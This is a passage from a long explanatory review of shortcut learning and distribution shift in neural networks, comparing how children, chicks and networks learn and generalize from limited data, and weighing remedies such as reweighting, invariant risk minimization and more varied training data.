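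Researchers can also divide the test cases into groups and report accuracy for the worst one. A network that relies on the background will have good average accuracy if most backgrounds are typical, but will do badly on the group with misleading backgrounds. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) did this for 194 models that match images with text. In one of the tests, UrbanCars, a model has to separate city cars from country cars such as jeeps and pickups. The pictures combine each type of car with a city or country background and a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups.

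Average accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the worst group. Three models scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet, but their accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group was 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 percent. Larger models did better on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.68) but no better on the worst group (0.05). In comparisons where only the model's size changed, larger models lost an average of 4.2 points on the worst group, but about half of them improved, so the effect of size seems unpredictable rather than harmful.

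These checks are harder to apply to models that write free text, because their answers don't come from a fixed set of labels. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that most ways of finding spurious correlations look for groups on which a model does badly at a defined classification task, and it proposes a method that doesn't need one. Models that describe pictures seem to take shortcuts too. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) says they report objects that aren't there, partly because certain objects and backgrounds often occur together in training. For example, such a model might mention a surfboard when shown an empty beach.

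The clearest examples of shortcuts in language models come from older models. According to Geirhos and colleagues, BERT could beat guessing on a test of reasoning about arguments by using the presence of the word "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed cues of this kind. Reasoning models from 2025 were less accurate when a problem's premises contradicted known facts, which suggests that they relied on familiar associations too. But those tests did not isolate a feature as precisely as swapping the letters on an X-ray did.

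Another approach is to look inside the network. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each internal channel of an image network contributed to its answer, then compared the result for each test image with the training average for its class. Larger differences went with larger drops in accuracy from training to test, with correlations mostly above 0.8. This measure could warn developers when a system is handling cases differently from those in training. It would probably miss a shortcut that still works on the test images, because the network would process them as it did the training images.

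### How well the remedies work

If developers know what the shortcut is, they can remove the feature it relies on or make that feature uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images followed shape in 81 percent of cue-conflict cases, compared with 22 percent for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though it had not trained on any of them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower, at 60.2 percent compared with 76.1, but a network trained on both sets and then again on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7 percent.

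Reweighting makes the existing data more informative. In the example with cows and camels, the background is misleading in 5 percent of the original photographs. If each of these counts 19 times as much as the others, the background agrees with the label in only half of the weighted data and no longer helps predict it. A set of 1,000 photographs has only 50 of these exceptions, which a large network can memorize, while a set of a million has 50,000. More data of the same kind can therefore help if the training method uses the exceptions and someone can identify them.

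A remedy that takes less computation is to retrain only the network's last layer on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation is absent. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2023 that this is enough for robustness to spurious correlations. It can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the true feature, in which case the network needs very little new data to stop relying on the shortcut. For one simple kind of network, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the harder feature hardly move from their starting values, so a new last layer would have little learned information about that feature to use.

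Other methods are designed to find the stable feature without anyone naming the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every training set. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one training set and 90 percent in the other, while shape agrees 75 percent of the time in both, so only shape meets this requirement. Ordinary training on the combined sets favours colour, because it agrees with the label more often on average (85 percent). On the test set where colour was misleading, IRM scored 66.9 percent, compared with 17.1 percent for ordinary training.

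The method has been less successful since. On a different set of coloured digits, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found it no better than ordinary training, although removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that it also failed in other cases, including versions of the task in which colour is the stable feature and shape is not.

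In the largest comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained each network on all domains except one and tested it on the one left out. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, IRM 66.0, and the best of eight specialised methods 67.2. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three ways they used to choose settings.

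Whether a method appears to work can depend on how researchers choose its settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using examples from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2 percent on coloured digits and ordinary training scored 58.5 percent. When they used only the training domains, both scored about 52 percent. The lower figure is more realistic because a developer preparing for an unfamiliar situation has no examples from it.

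Later results are similar. On five of the same collections, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 63.3 percent for ordinary training and 61.6 percent for IRM, though it warns that averages can be misleading. One possible explanation, from *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that the penalties in specialised methods make the network fit its training data less well, which lowers accuracy everywhere.

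Encouraging a variety of features has not helped language models so far. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of networks to learn different features from one another. This overcame spurious correlations in simple settings, but on out-of-distribution text, groups of language models trained this way did no better than ones that differed only by chance.

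Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the strong results of ordinary training to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). A network that sees the same cow in different colours learns that colour doesn't matter. The developer has to guess which alterations will be useful, so augmentation is another way to supply either variety or a prior.

### Whether the need for data causes shortcuts

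The repainted photographs are the best evidence that the variety of training data matters separately from its quantity. Each original appeared in only one style, so the new training set was no larger than the old one. The network's design also stayed the same, and only the relation between texture and object changed.

Results from Sarridis and colleagues suggest that more training data helps up to a point. The table shows average results for models trained on CommonPool, a group of unfiltered datasets of captioned web images.

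| Captioned images | ImageNet accuracy | Worst UrbanCars group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

The last step raised ImageNet accuracy by over 20 points but did not improve accuracy on the worst group. The deficit view predicts this pattern, though it is only one step, and the averages cover models that also differ in other ways.

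Sarridis and colleagues think selecting the data helps more. Models trained on a selected collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7 percent on the worst group, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1. They attribute the whole difference to selection, but their other results don't support that. At a billion images, filtered and unfiltered collections both scored 62.0 percent, and another selected collection, of 2.5 billion, averaged only 49.7. Filtering for good captions doesn't necessarily add the unusual combinations, such as a jeep beside a traffic light, that would discourage a model from learning a shortcut.

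Small training sets also make shortcuts more likely, partly because irrelevant features can match the labels by chance. Suppose an image has 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent. With 10 training images, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels perfectly, so about ten will. With 40 images, it is very unlikely that any will. Arjovsky and colleagues add that when examples are scarce, training has to favour simple rules more strongly, and spurious features are often simpler than the true one. A learner that draws conclusions from very few examples is therefore more likely to pick up a shortcut, unless its prior excludes the irrelevant features.

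People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart similar colours, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. This is an anecdote passed on by a colleague, not a published experiment. Students who learn a chapter by rote can do well on multiple-choice exams and then fail when a question requires them to apply the material. Neither rats nor students need millions of examples, so a learner can take shortcuts without needing vast amounts of data.

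Supporters of the deficit view can reply that people learn fewer shortcuts from the same data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but losing those surroundings disrupts people much less than it disrupts networks. If people choose better features because they have a better prior, that prior could also explain why they need fewer examples.

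The stars and moons are a small example of such a common cause. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut. These networks have a built-in rule that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture, which also reduces the data they need. But the networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant were convolutional too, so a built-in rule that prevents one shortcut can leave another open. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people have years of earlier visual experience.

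## Comparing people and networks on the same data

For a fair comparison, people and networks have to start with the same knowledge, see the same data, get the same feedback and be tested in the same way. If a student in a French class already speaks Spanish, getting better marks than a classmate who doesn't is no proof that she learns faster. Experimenters have equalized some of these conditions, but rarely all four.

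Giving people and networks the same amount of data also makes the results harder to interpret, because a single test score reflects both sample efficiency and generalization. To separate them, a researcher must either add a second test on a different kind of case or give the weaker learner more data and see whether it catches up.

### Children and distorted photographs

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, most of them on distorted photographs. A greyscale photograph appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a clock or a bear. Some photographs were clean. Others had up to 35 percent of their pixels turned black or white, or were warped.

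Accuracy rose with age, with the largest gain between the 4- to 6-year-olds and the 7- to 9-year-olds, and robustness changed little after nine. But the youngest children also made more mistakes on clean photographs. They recognized 36 percent of the clocks in these photographs, compared with 97 percent for adults, though they nearly matched adults on airplanes. Distortion reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced adults' accuracy, relative to each group's accuracy on clean photographs.

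By contrast, networks trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet were close to perfect on clean photographs but far below people on distorted ones. Networks trained on more images did better. The table compares the networks' average accuracy on moderately and heavily distorted photographs with children's.

| Network | Images in the training set | Accuracy on distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|
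| VGG-19 and ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 15 to 30 percent below ages 4 to 6 |
| BiT-M | 14 million | Similar to ages 6 to 7 |
| SWSL | 940 million | Similar to BiT-M |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | Similar to ages 13 to 15 (about 65 percent) |

Huber and colleagues compared these numbers with what a child sees by counting each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one point, as one image. They multiplied waking time by the fixation rate, which ranges from about 2.6 per second in the youngest children to 3.4 in adults. By this count, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen 779 million images. SWAG's training made two passes through its dataset, for a total of 7.2 billion images, about nine times as many.

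Counting every fixation favours the network, because many consecutive fixations land on the same scene. A 14-year-old has been awake for roughly 250 million seconds, so counting one new image per second raises the ratio of network images to human images to almost 30. The ratio is over 800 with the study's lowest estimate, one new image a minute, and without the network's second pass. BiT-M comes closest to children. It trained on 14 million images, about as many as a child of six and a half has seen at one every eight seconds, but it went through them many times. If repeats count, BiT-M needed nearly as many images as SWSL.

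The networks that caught up with people still classified pictures differently. When shape and texture pointed to different objects, people of every age followed shape in 88 to 97 percent of their correct answers, and even the networks trained on the most images followed it less. The researchers also measured how much observers' errors fell on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a complete match. On noisy pictures, the average was 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks. A network that relies on different features than people do could match them on these distortions and still fall behind on others.

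The study gave people and networks the same test but did not equalize their earlier experience. Children choose where to look and can touch what they see, and Huber and colleagues suggest that dreaming may give them extra practice. The test also slightly favoured people, because it used only photographs that at least two adults had recognized in earlier experiments. Even so, it is hard to explain a four-year-old's robustness by the number of images the child has seen.

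### Teaching people and networks the same new objects

*Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) equalized many more of the conditions for people and networks. The researchers used a program that imitates growth and evolution to create three families of objects, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf, which neither people nor networks had seen before. In each of six rounds, a person looked at the same 36 training images, guessed each object's family and learned whether the guess was right. The person then sorted 51 new images without feedback. Some showed the training objects from new angles, and others showed new members of the families.

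The researchers trained six kinds of network, 20 times each, on the same 36 images and gave them the same tests. They chose networks pretrained on ImageNet as a rough substitute for people's earlier visual experience.

| Learner | Correct on training images | Correct on new images | Average gap while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0% | 75.4% | 0.2 points |
| Three older networks | 92.3% | 74.6% | 10.7 to 23.2 points |
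| Three newer networks | 96.3% | 83.1% | 4.8 to 25.6 points |

By this measure, networks learned as much from each image as people did. Huber and colleagues call the gap in the last column a generalization lag. In their view, networks first learn details of the training images and only later turn them into knowledge that applies to new images, while people generalize immediately.

The lag is relative to each network's own training score. On new images, the networks kept up with people, and both were clearly better than guessing by the second round. A person who could memorize 36 pictures would show a gap too, so the small human gap may partly reflect people's weaker memory for pictures.

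The human results come from only seven people, because the researchers excluded five of the original 12: one who started above chance and four who showed no clear sign of learning. Leaving out those four probably raised the human average, so the networks might have looked more efficient than people if everyone had been included. The seven gave 357 answers in the last test, so their score is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, even before allowing for differences between people. The 0.7-point difference between people and the older networks is therefore too small to be meaningful. The researchers also used each network's best round but people's last one, which favored the networks.

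After pretraining on over a million photographs, the networks learned to sort objects into three families from the 36 images. This result counts against Patel's claim that trained networks need far more examples than people for each new skill, although this skill is a very small one. However, in an earlier study by Lee and DiCarlo, which Huber and colleagues cite, networks that could adjust only their final decision stage generalized from one or a few examples less well than people did.

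### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Experimenters can control everything a newborn animal has ever seen. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, compared networks with chicks that had hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned through only 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle while another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near their own object in all 11 new ranges of angles, showing that they recognized it. They could not have done so just by comparing the raw pictures, since turning an object could change its picture more than replacing it with the other object.

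The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a virtual chick. They used the images to train vision transformers, which are image networks that lack the convolutional network's built-in rule about patterns. Without labels, the transformers learned to form similar representations of images recorded less than a third of a second apart, because such images usually show the same thing.

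To test a network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. The networks did as well as the chicks or better. But the classifier learned from labeled images of both objects at 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. When the classifier was trained on labeled images from only one range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks. With no labels, the networks did significantly better than chance.

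The chicks and networks had the same surroundings but saw different numbers of images. The networks' 80,000 images amount to just over two hours of looking at ten images a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in 430,000 images on its first day, or about 3 million in the week. The networks therefore saw far fewer different images than the chicks, but they went through them 100 times, which gave them more exposures in total, 8 million.

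This is good evidence that a network can learn to recognize an object from new angles without a vast or varied dataset. Convolutional networks did 7.3 percent better than the transformers on the same images, so their built-in prior may have helped, but the task didn't require one.

### Learning from a child's view of the world

Children's surroundings are harder to copy, but researchers can record part of what a child sees. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, from cameras worn by 34 young children. Their network received one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. To do this, it had to use the first frame to work out what the objects looked like and the fragments of the later frame to tell how they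 had moved.

The researchers could then get answers from the network by changing its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they moved one small patch of the cup and saw which other parts of the predicted picture moved with it. Without training on any of the test tasks, the network was over 90 percent accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It was also competitive with specially trained networks at following motion in real videos. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

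The learning method mattered as much as the data. Another video network, V-JEPA2, predicted simple physical events almost perfectly with its developers' original training, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's video. The method that learned more from limited data also generalized better to other sources, since the test material did not come from the children's cameras. However, no children took these tests. The researchers assumed that people would be almost perfect and used specialized networks as the standard instead.

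A model can also learn efficiently from one source of data but fail on data from another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, trained a model of images and language from scratch on 478 hours of recordings of three infants. The model beat GPT-4o at some tasks involving numbers, but only after further training on thousands of examples of such tasks, and the tests were made mostly from the same recordings. It generalized very poorly to Ego4D, a collection of video from cameras worn by adults.

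### Learning grammar from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM competition provides the largest set of comparisons for text. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. In 2025 the organizers also limited training to about ten passes through the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right when it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81 percent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 percent for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. Charpentier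 and colleagues report that some entries were comparable on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did worse on a broader set of language tasks. A model can therefore come close to human performance on common grammar with about as many words as a child encounters.

The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that can swim is hungry" into a question, a child moves the main clause's "is" to the front to ask "Is the dog that can swim hungry?" A learner that always moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Can the dog that swim is hungry?" Both rules give the same result for short sentences like "The dog is hungry", so the wrong rule is a shortcut that fits most of what a child hears.

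Networks trained on about 10 million words from conversations with children did not follow the right rule. In another experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, GPT-2 models were hardly better than guessing at forming questions, and raising their training text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Children reach adult-like command of syntax by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Given the same amount of language, the networks generalize worse than children, and they need far more text to do well. At least for small models, both results match what the deficit view predicts.

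The comparison is still uneven. Children hear speech along with gestures and visible objects, and they hear it once, while the models reread text. Bazin and colleagues found that replacing Wikipedia with speech to children did not consistently change the models' scores. Either the two kinds of text are equally informative about grammar, or children use something in speech that the models can't.

Some kinds of generalization appear only with more data. One test asks for the past tense of made-up verbs such as "veed" and compares the model's preferences with people's. Charpentier and colleagues found that agreement began to rise only after the first 10 to 50 million words. In-context learning did not become reliable at this scale, and they cite evidence that the mechanism behind it needs 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to develop. This supports the cost view in one respect, because the extra text gives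 a large model, among other things, a faster way to learn.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the competition's fourth round, which keeps the same word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Everyday knowledge remains difficult for the models. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry that scored 59.5 percent on EWoK, a test of such knowledge. This was the best EWoK score in the 100-million-word track, but guessing would score 50. Another model from the same team learned words in an order that had no reliable relation to the order in which children learn them.

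### Generalizing from a single number

In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and compared its answers with existing data from people. When the only example was the number 15, people tended to accept nearby numbers and multiples of 5, while the model mostly accepted only 15.

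A standard account of human answers explains what the model may have been doing. It gives each possible set h a probability based on the n examples seen so far:

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)^n

P(h) is the prior, and |h| is how many numbers the set contains. Any set that lacks one of the examples gets a probability of zero. The second factor favours small sets, because a large set is less likely to produce exactly these examples. A person then averages over all the sets that remain possible.

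Suppose a learner ignores the prior and picks the set with the highest second factor. After seeing 15, it accepts only 15, because the set containing only that number scores 1, while the set of 20 multiples of 5 scores 1/20. If it then sees 70, the shortest unbroken range that includes both numbers has 56 members and scores 1/56², or 1/3,136. The multiples of 5 score 1/20², or 1/400, so the learner switches to that rule.

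This simplified learner fitted o1-mini better than the full account did, with a divergence of 0.42 compared with 0.49 (0 is a perfect match). The full account fitted people much better, at 0.30 compared with 0.66. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the full account as people's were. Its main disadvantage was that it needed more examples than people did.

The game has no correct answers, so accepting only 15 is cautious rather than wrong. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, and all three generalized less systematically than o1-mini. All these models are old now, and the result may not hold for current ones.

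### Where efficiency and generalization come apart

The table sorts the comparisons by whether the network needed more data and whether it generalized worse.

| Comparison | Needed more data? | Generalized worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted photographs, networks trained on 1.3 million images | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted photographs, network trained on 3.6 billion images | Yes | No |
| Forming questions, models trained on up to 50 million words | Yes | Yes |
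| Number game, one example | Yes | Yes |
| Number game, four examples | Yes | Little difference |
| New families of objects, after pretraining | No | No |
| One object from new angles | No clear sign | No |
| Infant video model on adults' video | Not compared with people | Poor outside its source |

On the photographs and the number game, networks generalized worse when data were scarce, but extra data removed most of the difference, which is evidence against a lasting deficit on those tests. The rows without a difference are weaker evidence for the cost view, because a new angle or another member of the same family is a modest change. None of the experiments tested people and networks on a new kind of task.

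The network trained on 3.6 billion images is nearly a counterexample to the claim that sample efficiency and generalization are the same property. It needed at least nine times as many images as a teenager but was about as accurate on distorted photographs. It would not be a counterexample if its training images included enough noisy pictures to make the distortions familiar.

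## Testing whether more data improves performance under distribution shift

The network that matched teenagers on distorted photographs may be robust because it trained on many images or because those images were varied. To separate these explanations, and to see whether the deficit in generalization persists with more data, researchers have trained many networks on different amounts and kinds of data and tested each one both in-distribution and under a distribution shift.

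### Moving along the line or above it

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, with the in-distribution test on the horizontal axis and the shifted test on the vertical axis. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. When models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on newly collected photographs in the same ten categories, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation among 1,060 models. Older methods such as nearest neighbours were on the same line as deep networks.

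The line is straight only after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the matching position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. Suppose that on this scale a model's score on the shifted test is always 0.35 lower than its in-distribution score.

| In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on the shifted test | Ratio of error rates |
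|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 98% | 2.4 |

On a line like this one, the deficit shrinks toward zero as both accuracies approach 100 percent. Models still always make more errors on the shifted test, and the ratio between the two error rates grows.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples of 1 to 80 percent of CIFAR-10. Training on more data moved the models further up the same line. So more data of the same kind improved accuracy under these shifts, but only as much as the improvement in in-distribution accuracy would predict.

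To measure anything beyond that, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the line predicts

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 networks, most of them trained on ImageNet. One shifted test was ImageNetV2, a new version of ImageNet's test set on which people do about as well as on the original. The paper fit a line predicting a network's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the original. Effective robustness is how far a network's shifted accuracy is above that line, so a network on the line scores zero. Cutting the number of training images per category by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but had no effect on effective robustness.

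Some networks trained on much larger collections did rise slightly above the line. Several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 percentage points, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google fell slightly below it. The benefit of a larger collection depends heavily on the shift, since the largest gain from extra data was 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

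### What raised CLIP above the line

Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP scored much further above the line than earlier networks had. Across seven shifted tests, it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift by up to 75 percent. On ImageNetV2, most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points and CLIP lost about 6, so its effective robustness there was roughly 6 points.

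In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several differences between CLIP and earlier networks one at a time. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these photographs and captions was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs with category labels. They then trained a network on 15 million web images without a language model, using the captions only to look up category names. It did about as well as a CLIP model trained on those images. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images.

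Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the explanation because models trained on random samples of a training set had all fallen on the same line. Those samples came from sets no larger than ImageNet, so they provide little evidence about what happens between 1.3 million and 400 million images. Taori and colleagues had suggested that size might matter only once in-distribution accuracy is nearly perfect.

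Radford and colleagues tested the effect of data from a single source more directly. They fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent. Average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, and accuracy on renditions fell by 4.7 points. Accuracy improved only on ImageNet and its close copy, ImageNetV2.

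CLIP also did badly at reading handwritten digits, a task most children can do. It read only 88 percent of the digits in a standard collection correctly, fewer than a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels. A search of its 400 million training images found almost none that resembled those digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP avoids the problem of brittle generalization instead of solving it. The hope is that the training data covers so much that "all data will be effectively in-distribution".

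### Swapping photographs for drawings

A fair test of variety has to hold the number of images constant. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the study that separated photographs from renditions, also includes such a test. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on 57 million photographs, then replaced some of the photographs with renditions and trained new models.

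| Training set of about 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Adding photographs did not have this effect. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random web images, and this ratio stayed nearly constant from 4 million to 57 million images.

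Of the image experiments, this one provides the best evidence for a persistent deficit, because the shift stayed fixed while the data grew more than tenfold. However, it covers only one such increase and compares networks with other networks rather than with people. The result also applies only while the training data exclude renditions.

However, models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This supports Amodei's claim that breadth leads to general skill, since learning from one kind of image made another kind easier to learn. The models still needed examples of the new kind.

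### What language models show

Language models follow similar curves. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to standard test questions. The two losses were related by

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

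K and κ describe the shape of the curve. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given collection could reach on the text and on the test, respectively, regardless of its size or how long it trained. E₂ is therefore the kind of floor the deficit view requires, but it applies only to a particular collection of training text. Training on a different collection moved the whole curve. The curve hardly moved when the model's size changed, or when a quite different design called Mamba replaced the transformer, the design behind most chatbots.

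The loss floor is an extrapolation, because no one has trained a model long enough to reach it. Even a perfect reader would have some loss, since a question can have several reasonable answers. A floor above zero therefore doesn't show that models do worse than people. The models the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, and the tests covered common sense and school subjects, which web text discusses at length.

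A model can also improve everywhere while some kinds of text fall further behind. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this with 255 language models trained on three collections of text. They divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a reference kind and fitted

ratio = γ × F^Δ

F is the amount of computing used in training, and γ sets the initial gap. The gap narrows as models grow if Δ is negative and widens if Δ is positive.

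For school and university subjects, the gap narrowed. On one collection, the loss on humanities questions was 29 percent higher than on science and mathematics questions for the smallest computing budget, but only about 3 percent higher with 100 times as much computing. Among regional varieties of English, some caught up with American English, some fell further behind and others kept the same gap. Varieties from places with more English speakers online tended to improve faster, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.84.

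*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* found a related pattern in models that simulate people from different parts of the world.

In that 2026 paper, results for a region followed a scaling trend more closely when the region's largest cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text (a rank correlation of 0.8). Both findings are correlations, and places that appear more often online may differ in other ways. But the findings suggest that a larger model trained on the same web text mostly gets better at what the web already covers well.

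### Shifts on which the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found some shifts with no linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. One task was to detect tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, the level of guessing, to 95 percent. A developer who improved the in-distribution score would learn almost nothing about how the system would do at the new hospital.

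Models that do better on a standard test set can also do worse on other data. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labeled photographs on which better models did worse. For many standard models, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60 to 80 percent, accuracy on these photographs fell by about 20 points. The researchers chose the photographs to produce this effect, so the result shows that such cases exist but not that they are common.

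Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases within standard tests. Their largest example used 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Across the models, in-distribution accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 images from a hospital system that supplied no training data, but at −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of those images.

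Average accuracy can hide a reversal this large. Suppose the model that does better in-distribution is 2 points worse than the other on three quarters of the new images and 10 points better on the rest. Its overall accuracy on the new images is still 1 point higher, because 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1.

The researchers searched for subsets with a negative correlation, so finding some is not surprising, but they chose the images using one group of models and checked the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The subsets varied widely in size. About half of a collection of online comments showed a clear negative correlation, compared with 6 percent of a collection of sketches.

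*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the upward line appears because popular tests leave out shifts that make a shortcut harmful. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) links downward slopes to severe shifts, for example in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the training data contain many shortcuts. If both papers are right, the many straight lines reported partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to test.

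These studies show that a better in-distribution score can come with worse performance elsewhere. More data of the same kind reliably improves the in-distribution score, but none of the studies varied the amount of data alone, so they don't prove that adding data would make a model worse on the images concerned. More varied data can help, as it can with other shortcuts, though in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) the improvement on unseen kinds of shortcut came with lower accuracy on ordinary images.

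### Variety of tasks

The same contrast between variety and volume appears when models learn tasks instead of images. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers to do linear regression in context. Each task had a hidden set of weights. The model saw several inputs with their noisy outputs, then predicted the output for another input. The researchers varied how many different sets of weights appeared in pretraining.

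When pretrained on few tasks, the model behaved as if every new task were one it had trained on. It compared the examples in its input with the pretraining tasks and blended the ones that fitted best, which failed when a new task had different weights. Above a threshold number of pretraining tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for any set of weights, and could solve tasks that were not in its training data.

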